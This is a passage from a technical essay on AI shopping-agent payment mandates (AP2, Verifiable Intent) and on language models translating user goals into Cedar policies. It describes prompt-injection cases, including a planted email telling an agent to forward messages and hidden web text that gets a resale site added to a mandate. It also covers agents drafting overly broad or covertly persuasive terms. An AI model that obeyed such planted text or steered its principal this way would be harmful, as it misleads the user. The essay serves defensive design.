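    acceptable_items:
      H17-1212-A   "12 December, block A"
      H17-1212-B   "12 December, block B"

open payment mandate
  payment.amount_range:  max 100000, USD
  payment.reference:     hash of the open checkout mandate
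```

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two types of constraint, and AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight:

| Constraint | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | The sellers that may accept the order |
| Line items | The products and the quantity of each |
| Amount range | The highest and, optionally, lowest payment |
| Allowed payees | Who may receive the money |
| Allowed payment instruments | Which cards or accounts the agent may use |
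| Allowed payment initiation providers | Which firms may start a bank payment |
| Execution date | The earliest and latest payment dates |
| Reference | Ties the payment to one open checkout mandate |
| Budget | Total spending under a reusable mandate |
| Agent recurrence | How often the agent may reuse the mandate |

The $700 pair for the wrong night fails under this mandate because those tickets have a different product code. The pair at the back also fails if the box office gives each block its own code. The front-row pair at $1040 fails on price. AP2 treats that kind of failure as final for the mandate, so the price is a hard constraint. The agent can still show the principal the $1040 order and ask them to sign a closed mandate for it directly, but that is a new approval.

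### Matching a basket to a mandate

The line-items constraint has the most elaborate test. In AP2's example, a principal wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A basket with socks and either the red or the blue shoes passes, but a basket with both pairs of shoes or only one item fails.

AP2 suggests testing this as a maximum-flow problem, which asks how much water can run from a source to a drain through pipes of limited capacity. The verifier builds the network as follows:

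1. It runs a pipe from the source to each entry in the mandate, with a capacity equal to the quantity wanted. Here that is one for shoes and one for socks.
2. It connects each entry to every basket item whose product code is on that entry's list. These pipes have no limit.
3. It runs a pipe from each basket item to the drain, with a capacity equal to the number of that item in the basket.

The basket passes only if the maximum flow equals both the total quantity in the mandate and the total quantity in the basket.

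| Basket | Mandate total | Basket total | Maximum flow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red shoes, socks | 2 | 2 | 2 | Pass |
| Red shoes, blue shoes | 2 | 2 | 1 | Fail |
| Red shoes | 2 | 1 | 1 | Fail |
| Red shoes, blue shoes, socks | 2 | 3 | 2 | Fail |

The second basket has two pairs of shoes, though the mandate calls for only one, and no socks. In the last, the agent has bought everything the principal wanted and something extra.

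Simple counting is enough for shoes and socks, but the flow test matters when the lists overlap. Suppose a principal wants one aisle seat, which can only be seat 1, and one other seat in the same row, which can be seat 1, 2 or 3. The agent buys seats 1 and 2. A program that starts with the second entry might assign seat 1 to it, find no aisle seat left and refuse a valid order. The maximum flow is two whichever entry the program handles first, so every seller that computes it correctly gets the same answer.

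Requiring exact totals also stops the agent from buying the tickets one at a time, because an order for a single $600 ticket fails when the mandate asks for two. AP2 notes that the test doesn't support spreading a mandate over several orders, and that any extension allowing it would have to prevent duplicates. A good order could also fail if the box office listed its booking fee as a separate product, because the basket would then contain three items.

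### What product codes leave out

The test compares only product codes, so the mandate has no field for "close to the main stage". The principal's software can approximate it by listing the codes of acceptable blocks, as above, but that depends on how the seller numbers its products. If a box office uses one code for the whole concert, the mandate can't distinguish the front row from the back. If every seat has its own code, the mandate would need to list hundreds of codes. If the seller publishes no codes until the sale opens, a mandate signed before then can't list any. AP2's documentation does allow requests without a specific product code, but a seller that is unsure whether it can meet such a request may bring the principal back to confirm or supply more details.

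The mandate above also doesn't guarantee that the two friends sit together. One ticket in block A and one in block B gives a flow of two, so the basket passes. But AP2's description of the `acceptable_items` field requires exactly one of the items to be present, which seems to rule out the mixed pair. The documentation doesn't specify whether the algorithm or the field description takes precedence, so a seller would accept or refuse the order depending on which it follows.

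Product titles keep some plain language, but they don't affect the match. In AP2's example of a sneaker purchase, the open mandate has the title "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". The seller's order adds "Women's 9" to the title and still matches because the codes are the same. In the mandate, the size appears only inside the code, so a principal shown only the title would have approved a size 9 without seeing it. The order would also match if the shared code belonged to an entirely different shoe. AP2 therefore answers the question about Ricardian contracts by always giving the code precedence over the words next to it. This is workable as long as the agent, which fills in the titles in AP2, does so correctly.

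### Ambiguous numbers

Typed fields can be ambiguous too. AP2 defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but the example below the definition gives a maximum of 100.50. That could mean $100.50 or, read as cents, about a dollar. Strict software would reject it because it isn't a whole number. A complete mandate later on the same page uses 20000 as the limit for a $199 purchase, which fits the definition and suggests that 100.50 is a mistake. The example was still in AP2's documentation on 25 August 2026.

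The budget constraint has a similar problem. Its maximum is a "number" with no unit, and the example is 1000.00. Payment amounts are in cents, so software that compared the two directly would read the $199 shoes as 19900 and reject the purchase, though the budget was surely meant to be $1000. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the principal's app writes 100000, meaning cents, and the verifier reads it as dollars, the principal has authorised $100,000.

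Sellers can also be hard to match. AP2's definition of a merchant requires an identifier and a name. The complete example mandates include both, but the short examples for the allowed-merchants and allowed-payees constraints give only a name and a website. The rule requires the merchant to be "present" in the list, but doesn't specify whether a seller with the same name and a changed website still counts as present.

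A few lines of editing could fix these faults, but could not make "close to the main stage" precise. Still, a principal who signs a limit of 100.50 will not know that two banks might interpret it differently.

### Showing each party only part of a mandate

A full mandate can contain more than a seller needs to know. A principal who would accept tickets from either of two sellers may not want each to learn about the other. AP2 addresses this with SD-JWT, a signed-data format that allows selective disclosure.

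For each entry that the agent may need to hide, the software generates a random string, joins it to the entry and hashes the result. The signature covers the hashes, not the entries. The agent keeps the entries with their random strings and gives each verifier only the ones it needs. The verifier hashes what it receives and checks that the result is among the signed hashes. In the ticket case, the first seller would see its own name and one unexplained hash, so it would know that the principal had approved another seller but not which one. The trusted surface may add decoy hashes to hide the number of approved sellers as well.

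An agent can safely hide entries in AP2's lists because the lists contain only permitted options. Hiding an entry gives the verifier fewer options to match against, so the worst result is a refusal. A list of forbidden sellers would be unsafe, because an agent could hide the entry that ruled out the seller it was about to use. AP2 requires anyone defining a new constraint to specify which of its fields the agent can hide, and it is easy to make a serious mistake in doing so. In the published examples, the agent can hide sellers and products but not the quantity or the price limit.

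The split between the two mandates also protects privacy, because the payment firms receive a hash of the order instead of a list of what the principal bought. To stop them from working out the contents by hashing guesses, AP2 relies on the randomness in the seller's signature, which is included in the hash. A seller whose signature method always produces the same signature for the same order must add a random string.

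### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) is a draft specification that uses the same signed-data format. Google helped develop it, according to Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that the two companies contributed both designs to the Alliance, where a working group will review and develop them further.

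When the agent acts alone, Verifiable Intent builds a chain of three layers:

| Layer | Who signs | Main contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider of the payment credential | The user's identity, the card's last four digits and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
| 2 | The user's device | The constraints and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3 | The agent | The final payment for the card network and the final order for the seller | About 5 minutes |

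Each of the first two layers contains the key that signs the next one, so a verifier can follow the chain from the agent's order back to the card. The agent splits the last layer in two so that the network doesn't see the basket, and a shared hash shows that both halves concern the same order. If the user is present to approve the final order, the chain needs only two layers, and the second lasts about 15 minutes. Because of the 30-day limit, a user who wants concert tickets that go on sale in six weeks would have to sign again.

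Verifiable Intent specifies that verifiers enforce the amount, payee and merchant when the agent acts, while product name, brand, color and size are descriptive fields that provide context. Mastercard's example is an instruction to buy a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named tennis shop. The limit and the shop are enforceable. If the record also describes the racket as red, a verifier can't reject a blue one for its color alone.

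The description still has some value because the user signed it. If the agent buys a blue racket, a signed record containing the word "red" is better evidence of what the user wanted than AP2's product codes. How to use that evidence is unsettled, because the specification leaves dispute resolution out of scope. A principal who sees "red" and "$300" in the same list on the approval screen could reasonably assume that both are limits, so the screen should show which terms the verifier will enforce.

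The original version of OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, from September 2025, avoided most of these questions by covering less. The buyer confirmed the order in the chat, and the payment provider then issued a token limited to one seller, one checkout session, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The token had no terms for the product and no text. That is enough when the buyer has just looked at the basket, but it doesn't let an agent shop for tickets overnight.

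### Constraints a verifier doesn't recognise

AP2 and Verifiable Intent both let people add new types of constraint, so a verifier will sometimes meet one it doesn't recognize. Suppose the principal's app adds a constraint that the row number must be 10 or lower, but the box office's software doesn't recognize it. Ignoring the constraint would let the agent buy a ticket in row 40, giving it more authority than the principal signed for. Verifiable Intent requires the verifier to reject the whole mandate, because a constraint that nobody can evaluate leaves the agent's authority without a bound (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026).

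AP2 has the same rule, but the seller can return an error called `unresolved_constraint`, which signals that the agent may ask the principal to approve the order directly. This allows a crude way to put the wish about seats into a mandate. The principal's app could include "close to the main stage" as a constraint type that no seller can evaluate. The agent would find seats, the seller would return the error, and the principal would look at the seating plan and decide. The principal would get the seats they want but would have to be available when the tickets go on sale.

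The drawback of failing closed is that new vocabulary spreads slowly. A principal who adds a useful new limit loses access to every seller that hasn't updated its software, so principals have a strong incentive to stick to the original types.

### Conditions outside the purchase

The constraints so far concern the transaction itself. Borthwick and Msebenzi propose constraints on the state of the world when the agent acts. For example, an agent may hold a valid mandate to buy a share when the exchange has halted trading, or to pay from a digital wallet that no longer holds enough money. The agent shouldn't go ahead in either case, even if the seller, price and product are all right.

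Under the proposal, the mandate gives a web address where the verifier can get a signed statement about the condition, called an attestation, from a party outside the transaction. The mandate also sets the attestation's maximum age in seconds. The verifier fetches the attestation, checks its signature and age, and refuses the purchase if the condition doesn't hold. This resembles a third-party caveat in a macaroon, except that with a macaroon the agent collects the confirmation and presents it. Borthwick and Msebenzi require the verifier to check for itself and forbid it from relying on the agent's claim.

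For the concert, the promoter could publish a signed statement that the event is still going ahead in hall 17 on 12 December. The agent would then be unable to buy tickets after the promoter had moved the concert to another hall, a change that checking a list of seating blocks wouldn't reveal.

The age limit needs careful choice because an attestation can become outdated before it reaches the limit. Suppose a mandate accepts attestations up to 60 seconds old. The exchange's status service signs "open" at 9:59:30, trading halts at 10:00:00, and the agent's order arrives at 10:00:20. The attestation is 50 seconds old, so the verifier accepts it although the market has closed. A five-second limit would have prevented this, but would also require a new attestation for almost every order. The draft sets no default because the tolerable delay depends on the decision. A verifier must reject a constraint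 that omits the limit.

All such constraints must hold, and the verifier checks them before it checks the price or the product. It must check every constraint, even after one fails, and list each failure separately so that someone reviewing a refusal can see which conditions held. The agent must also check them before it prepares an order, but it stops at the first failure.

A limit of this kind blocks the purchase when the attestation service is down, so the principal could miss the tickets because of an outage at an unfamiliar company. The proposal also requires the principal to trust that company, whose evidence is only as reliable as the data it gets from the exchange or the wallet.

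The draft is an individual submission with no official standing at the IETF, and its two example types, for markets and wallets, have separate specifications. Borthwick has disclosed a patent that covers the wallet check but, according to the disclosure, not the wider family. Under the fail-closed rule, a verifier that doesn't recognise these constraints must reject any mandate containing one. A principal who adds the market check before sellers and payment firms support it therefore won't be able to buy anything with that mandate.

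## Turning a plain-language goal into rules with a language model

Few people will look up a box office's product codes or write a price limit in cents, but a language model can do this for them. The model receives the person's goal and some context, such as a list of the agent's tools, and drafts rules in a formal language. Software checks the draft, sometimes with a person's help. Ordinary code then tests each of the agent's actions against the rules without using a language model.

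A malicious web page may still mislead the agent during the task, but it can't change which actions the rules allow. However, if the model made a mistake when drafting the rules, the code will enforce that mistake every time.

### The ticket instruction in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. Its policies consist of `permit` and `forbid` rules, and it allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. Cedar calls whoever makes the request the "principal", which here is the agent, not the person it acts for.

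From the ticket instruction and a description of the seller's purchase tool, a model might draft this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
  action == Action::"buy_tickets",
  resource == Seller::"hall-17-box-office"            // invented
)
when {
  context.event == "hall-17-2026-12-12" &&            // invented
  context.quantity == 2 &&                            // stated
  ["A", "B", "C"].contains(context.block) &&          // invented
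  context.total_cents <= 100000 &&                    // stated, except fees
  context.now >= datetime("2026-12-07T09:00:00Z") &&  // invented
  context.now < datetime("2026-12-12T18:00:00Z")      // invented
};
```

The comments mark every value that isn't in the instruction as invented. Some of these values are probably right. The model could copy the event identifier if it saw the listing on the principal's screen, and it could look up when the sale opens. Limiting the total rather than the ticket price makes booking fees count towards the $1000. The choice of blocks A to C is a guess. Naming the box office as the only seller rules out resale sites, which nobody asked the principal about.

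The draft also leaves out the requirement for adjacent seats, because the tool has no field for them. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so the agent could buy two tickets at 9:00 and two more at 9:01.

A model doesn't have to fill every gap. In Armesto and Kolb's travel example, the record includes an instruction for the agent to ask for the meeting time if nobody has supplied it, and a ticket draft could include a similar one for the seating blocks.

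### What the model sees and when the rules become fixed

A model that knows more about a task can write better rules for it, but an attacker may have written some of what the model reads. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that gives the model only trusted material: the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted, such as email addresses and file names. The model doesn't see the contents of emails or files. It writes a set of rules for the task, with a reason for each, and the rules stay fixed while the agent works.

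In one example, Alice asks the agent to get her unread work emails and respond to any urgent ones. The model's rules ban deleting email and allow sending it only from Alice to a colleague, with "urgent" in the subject line. Alice never mentioned subject lines, and this rule would block a reply to an urgent email titled "Server down" if the agent kept the title.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. The agent completed 12.0 tasks on average with Conseca, 14.0 with no rules, and none under a fixed policy that banned all changes. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security problems. Without rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. Conseca blocked the forwarding on every task except the one where the user had told the agent to do whatever the urgent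 emails asked. The design is weak on tasks of that kind because the model has to write the rules before anyone has read the emails.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the rules change during the task. The model writes the initial rules from the request and the list of tools. When a tool returns something new, the model may propose a revision. A solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, then compares the revision with the current rules. If the revision permits nothing that the current rules forbid, the system applies it automatically. Any other revision needs approval.

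Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, and one item is to summarize recent messages and post the summary to Slack. Adding the Slack tool is an expansion, so it needs approval. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model can restrict posting to that account, and the system applies the change automatically. If another email then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model might follow it and propose adding the email tool, but the solver will flag that as an expansion.

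Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions that Muruaga also used. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. The approver in that test accepted every expansion, so the improvement came from the rules the model wrote, not the solver or careful approval. The initial rules alone cut the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of revisions were expansions. Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the rules, such as a web page that steers the agent to a worse pair of seats in block C.

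Conseca and Progent write rules for one task at a time. AWS offers a similar translation step for a company's standing rules, in a service that became generally available in March (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). An administrator describes in plain language which tools an agent may call and under what conditions. A model then translates the description into Cedar, using the tools' own descriptions for vocabulary, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. The rules take effect when the administrator attaches them to a gateway between the agent and its tools. The post says automated checks significantly improved accuracy but gives no figure.

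AWS has since added translation into Dogwood, a related language whose rules can refer to what the agent did earlier in the session, so a Dogwood rule could stop the second pair of tickets. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows how easily the model can write a guess into such a rule. In its example, a bank's policy blocks a transfer if the total transferred in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. The policy doesn't specify whether failed transfers count, and the model counts every attempt. With the same reading, a $1000 ticket budget would block a second try at a $700 purchase after the card network declined the first.

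Before translating, the AWS service sets aside rules that Dogwood can't express, such as an instruction to act in the customer's best financial interest. It would probably also set aside "close to the main stage", and the principal would at least learn that nothing enforces it.

In *Structural Enforcement of Goal Integrity in AI Agents via Separation-of-Powers Architecture*, Xiang (2026) tries to keep the model's output tied to the request. A model turns the request into a typed intent, chosen from a fixed vocabulary. The system hashes the request together with a session identifier and the time, and every intent must carry that hash. A separate model scores how similar the type of intent is to the wording of the request, and the system rejects intents that score low. A human-maintained table lists what each type of intent allows. After further checks, the system issues a single-use token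 for the action, valid for at most five minutes.

On 5,000 tasks designed to steer the model toward a different goal, attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time, compared with 41.2% without the hash and similarity checks. The system accepted 6.3% of drifted intents and rejected 4.8% of legitimate ones. Xiang set the similarity threshold at 0.82 in this test, but the default is 0.40, so a default installation would presumably let more attacks through.

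The hash identifies the request but does not show that the model understood it. An intent to buy tickets for the wrong night would still have the correct hash, and probably a good similarity score too, since the principal did ask for tickets. Xiang acknowledges that an intent can be traceable and still be wrong.

### How often the translation is wrong

Two studies from 2026 measure how well the rules match the request. Attack rates don't measure this, because rules that are wrong in harmless ways still block attackers.

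Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave models a written requirement and a schema, which lists the fields and actions a policy may mention. They graded each Cedar policy with three kinds of check, and a policy had to pass every check to count as correct. In the ticket example, a ceiling check would fail any policy that permits a $1040 purchase. A floor check would fail one that refuses a pair in block A for $700 on the right night. A liveness check requires only that the policy permit at least one request from a given set.

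*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) compared policies with reference versions and counted a match only if both permitted exactly the same requests. It also tested a method in which a reviewer approves the meaning of each sentence before the model writes the policy.

| Study | Task | Sample | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Requirement to Cedar, schema supplied | 375 synthetic scenarios | GPT-6 Astra | 33.6% |
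| Same | Same | Same | Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% |
| Same | Same | Same | Qwen3.5-9B, trained for the task | 46.9% |
| Vatsa and colleagues | Requirement to Cedar, schema supplied | 200 synthetic cases | GPT-6-Luna, direct | 66.0% |
| Same | Same | Same | GPT-6-Luna, with reviewed steps | 89.0% |

Nearly all the wrong policies were valid Cedar. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid code for 97.9% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 5 for all of them, so a syntax checker would have accepted about two wrong policies for every correct one.

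Many of the requirements in these tests combine approval stages, separate duties and exceptions, so a current model would probably handle the logic of a ticket purchase much better. But the test requirements are easier to interpret, because the researchers generated the text from structured rules and each requirement was meant to have a definite answer, which "close to the main stage" lacks. Zhou and colleagues also warn that their automatically generated checks may accept only one reading of an ambiguous requirement, so some of the policies marked wrong may be reasonable readings.

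Models do better when the text contains everything they need. Vatsa and colleagues cite an earlier test in which models tried to recreate an existing policy from a description of it. Reasoning models reproduced the policy's meaning 93.7% of the time, and other models 45.8%.

Real documents are harder to turn into rules. Vatsa and colleagues also had GPT-6-Luna write both the schema and the policy from the requirements of iTrust, a healthcare system. The model's schema could express 189 of 208 test requests, but the policy decided only 51 of those correctly because the schema was too general to preserve the distinctions the rules depended on. When the steps were reviewed, the policy decided 179 of 181 requests correctly.

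### Loose, tight, missing and invented rules

A single accuracy figure hides the fact that some errors cost far more than others.

| Error | Ticket example | How the principal finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Too loose | The agent may buy for any night | After a wrong purchase, if at all |
| Too tight | Only row 1 counts as close | The agent fails to buy tickets |
| Missing | Nothing requires adjacent seats | On arriving at the hall |
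| Invented | Blocks A to C | By reading the draft, if it marks guesses |

Exceptions are a common source of loose rules. One requirement in Zhou and colleagues' data lets finance managers make payments only during working hours. Each invoice also needs approval, unless the manager is on the company network. A model may write the network exception as a separate `permit` rule. Because Cedar needs only one matching `permit` to allow a request, managers on the company network can then make payments outside working hours.

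The same thing could happen with the tickets. If the principal adds "you can go to $1100 for the front row", a model might write a second `permit` for front-row seats up to $1100 and leave out the event. The agent could then buy front-row seats to any event the box office sells.

Rules that are too strict are usually safer than rules that are too loose, but the principal still doesn't get the tickets. A `permit` rule with a missing condition allows more than it should, while a policy with a missing `permit` rule allows less.

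### What automated checks can find

Validation against the schema catches a rule that refers to `seat_row` when the tool only reports `block`. AWS then uses automated reasoning to detect rules that permit everything, refuse everything or can never apply. In one of its examples, a refund rule requires the customer's tier to be both gold and platinum, because the author wrote "and" instead of "or". By default, AWS refuses to create a policy if this analysis finds a problem, though the administrator can override this. Neither check would catch a rule that names the wrong night, since that night is still a valid value.

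Automated reasoning can also compare two policies. Suppose two models translate the ticket instruction, and their drafts differ only in listing blocks A to C and blocks A and B. Cedar's analysis tool turns each draft into a logical formula over the fields of a request, then gives the solver this problem:

```
find a request r such that
    draft_1 permits r   and   draft_2 refuses r
```

The solver might return a request for two tickets in block C on 12 December for $700. With the drafts swapped, it proves that no such request exists, so the second draft is strictly narrower. An app could then ask the principal whether block C is close enough, a much easier question than whether twelve lines of Cedar are correct.

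A comparison like this covers every possible request, so it catches differences that people miss. In an AWS example, a policy refuses discounts on limited-edition products, and an edit limits the refusal to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, so the tool reports the edited policy as more permissive, even though the longer rule looks stricter. The method works because Cedar has no loops, which keeps the formulas simple enough for a solver to decide.

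If both drafts name the wrong night, the solver will correctly report that they are equivalent. It also can't find a difference that the schema can't express. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a musician who lets band members download her album. If the schema records only that someone has the role "band member", members of any band can download it, and no later check will detect the error, because every check uses the same schema.

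Their own method has the solver compare a policy with reviewed conditions, which are a better reference than another draft. A model splits the document into small conditions, and a person or another model reviews each one in plain English beside its source sentence. If the text doesn't state whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the system asks. Software then combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings on what the policy permits, and the model writes a policy to fit between them. If the policy permits too much, the system tells the model to tighten it and gives an example of a request that should have failed. If it permits too little, the system tells the model to loosen it.

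In a separate test by Zhou and colleagues, detailed feedback of this kind raised a model's success rate from 42.9% to 64.0%. The feedback showed the model which checks it had failed, with example requests. Telling the model only that it had failed raised the rate by two percentage points.

Vatsa and colleagues can guarantee that the finished policy satisfies the floors and ceilings, but not that the reviewer approved the right ones.

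### Test cases and translation back into prose

Example purchases are easier to judge than rules. The principal's app could show a pair in block C for $700 and a pair in block D for $400, with the verdict for each, and let the principal object. AWS similarly recommends that companies run generated policies in a log-only mode, which records verdicts without enforcing them.

A model that also writes the tests may repeat its misreading in them. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) describes a pipeline that translates written rules into Rego, another policy language, and generates test requests from the same extracted elements. Of 389 policies, 371 compiled. The compiled policies passed 98.9% of the tests in which the policy should refuse a request, but only 82.2% of those in which it should permit one. A policy that refuses everything would pass every refusal test, so the higher figure doesn't by itself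 show that the policies are correct. The paper attributes the lower figure mainly to faulty tests for complex policies, not to the code. A person still has to look at the failures to find out whether the test or the code is wrong.

Back-translation turns the rules back into prose so that someone can compare it with the original. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) automates the comparison. The system rewrites each rule as an English sentence, and a separate model call checks whether the source sentence states that rule, using the two preceding sentences as context. Five simple checks that don't use a model look for errors this step can't detect, and a person reviews any rule flagged by either process. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) skips back-translation and has a model score the policy's meaning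 directly against a list of criteria, alongside conventional checks.

Translating the rules back into plain language can introduce errors. In *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026), a model summarised a set of three rules and merged two that overlapped, which brought its accuracy score down to 90%. A summary can also leave out details the principal needs to check. If a model describes the ticket policy as "two seats near the stage for this concert", the principal will recognise their own words and approve without learning that the code lists blocks A to C and a particular night. Fixed templates would avoid this by printing the actual values, as Schrock's approval screens do.

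Even an accurate description of the rules helps only if the principal reads it carefully and notices what is missing. An agent that drafts its own rules may also influence how the principal reads that description.

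## When the agent drafts its own mandate

Most people won't ask a separate tool to write their rules. In AP2 the shopping agent drafts the mandate itself, and the principal only reads and approves it.

### From draft to signature

AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes the sequence:

1. The agent writes the mandate content, which for an absent principal is a set of constraints.
2. A trusted surface shows the content to the principal.
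3. The principal approves it, for example with a fingerprint.
4. The trusted surface has the mandate signed and returns it to the agent, which keeps it until a verifier asks for it.

The specification doesn't cover how the agent gets from the conversation to the draft.

A trusted surface can be a wallet app, a browser, a phone's operating system or a plain screen inside the agent's own app. It must run on ordinary code to defend against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads. If a model ran the approval screen, a malicious web page could change what the principal saw. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent, including the principal's own, as a potential attacker.

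A verifier also needs some reason to believe that the surface really prompted the principal. AP2 offers two options. An outside issuer, such as a bank, can give the principal a credential and vouch for the wallet that holds it, and the principal can then use that credential with many agents. Or the verifier can trust the agent's provider directly. The provider's app then shows the screen and signs with the provider's key, which the provider must keep out of the agent's reach. The second option is simpler, but one company then supplies the agent that drafts the mandate, the screen and the signature.

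Either way, the agent can't approve its own draft or change the terms after approval, as long as the screen shows the same terms that the key signs. In AP2's sample request for a wallet, the agent sends two objects, one with text for the confirmation screen, including a price of USD 150.00 and a table listing one Adult Holland Lop Rabbit, and one with the mandates to sign. The sample has no check that the two match, so it would be safer for the surface to generate its display from the mandates, as Schrock proposes.

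The trusted surface doesn't protect against badly chosen constraints in a draft. Suppose that, before drafting, the agent reads a fan page with hidden text claiming that SeatSwap, a resale site, is the official seller. The agent adds SeatSwap to the allowed merchants. The surface displays the name correctly, the principal approves, and the signature is valid. AP2's list of threats includes an attacker steering the agent toward a bad purchase, and AP2 relies on the signed constraints to limit the damage. This works if the attacker reaches the agent after signing, but not if the agent was already misled when it drafted the constraints.

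### A draft with no false statement

A draft can also change what the principal ends up authorising without an attacker and without a lie. Suppose the principal gives the usual instruction, having mentioned earlier that their friend uses a wheelchair. The agent prepares this screen (the layout and the extra terms are invented for illustration):

```
approval screen
  Two tickets, 12 December, up to $1000
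  Choose your seats:
    ( ) Floor, near the stage     from $480 each
    ( ) Block A                   from $350 each
    ( ) Block B                   from $290 each
  [x] Accept separate seats if there is no pair
  Sellers: recognised ticket sellers

terms signed if the principal picks the floor
  acceptable item:    H17-1212-FLOOR (rows 1 to 60)
  allowed merchants:  Hall 17 Box Office and 14 resale sites
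  adjacent seats:     not required
  quantity:           2
  maximum:            100000 cents, USD
```

Every line on the screen is true, since the floor is the area nearest the stage.

| How the draft steers | Where it happens |
|---|---|
| A limit is too wide | 14 resale sites may sell the tickets, though the principal never mentioned resale |
| A wish is missing | Nothing requires step-free access |
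| A default decides | The agent may split the pair unless the principal unticks a box |
| The order favours one option | The most expensive seats come first |
| The summary sounds narrower than the terms | "Near the stage" describes a code that covers 60 rows |

An agent might draft wide terms simply because they make a refusal less likely. Its provider might also earn a commission on resale tickets.

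Omissions can be deliberate. A blog post by ArthurChiao quotes instructions, apparently from AP2's 2025 sample shopping agent, that tell the agent never to put the user's guidance on price in the mandate and to use it only to filter recommendations. The likely reason is privacy, because the seller would read the mandate and learn how much the user was willing to pay. But a user who had set a $1000 limit would have signed a mandate that left it out. AP2 version 0.2 handles this better by putting the limit in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment firms.

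Sellers can shape the choice too. In an example from AP2's 2025 documentation, a seller finds three kinds of seats that fit the request and asks the principal to choose among them. The seller decides which three to show, and may instead skip the question and supply the cheapest tickets that qualify.

The default with the largest effect may be whether the agent can buy without asking. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. A draft that turns on autonomous buying by default therefore gives the agent more authority than most people would choose.

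### How much drafts move people

No experiment has tested people approving mandates like the one above, but several come close. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book to keep from a real catalog. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine and others a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The last column below shows the average share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion count as zero.

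| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Chance alone would give 20%. Putting sponsored books first made little difference, so the order of the seats on the approval screen probably matters less than the words "near the stage". The labels didn't help much either, since the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant.

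The researchers told these chatbots to sell, so the 61.2% shows what a drafter can do when it is trying to persuade, not what an ordinary one does. The stakes were also low, since only about a third of participants preferred their book to $1 in cash. But participants the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others, and most stood by that decision after learning about the promotion. A principal may also come to want what the draft suggested, which makes it hard to establish later what they wanted before they read it.

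Product order may matter more when the shopper is a model. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, ABxLab, that varied prices, ratings, product order and short nudges, and found large and predictable shifts in what AI agents chose. A seller could therefore influence the mandate an agent drafts before the principal is asked to approve it.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the closest test of delegation. The researchers gave 248 people six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by card, and an agent that wrote a step-by-step plan for each. Some participants could edit the plan before the agent acted, and others had to accept it as written. Three of the plans had flaws. The researchers scored how well people's trust matched the quality of each plan, from 0 to 1. Most people trusted both the good and the flawed plans, so average scores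 were between 0.75 and 0.97 for the good plans and between 0.03 and 0.27 for the flawed ones.

Being able to edit the plan helped in one case, where the agent had combined two payments into one step. None of the participants who had to accept that plan completed the task correctly, compared with 10 to 13% of those who could edit it. But participants also edited the three plans that were already perfect, lowering their average quality from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Today's models would probably write fewer flawed plans, so the harm from needless edits would matter relatively more.

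People also accept AI drafts of their own opinions. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to write paragraphs on political questions. A model then wrote its own version of each, and the writers had to edit it until it reflected their view. They changed it only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to what they had written. Other people, who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, judged the AI-assisted writers more extreme in their views (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and more confident (by 7.8). Most writers did not want to look more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about these effects changed neither how often people edited nor which version they preferred.

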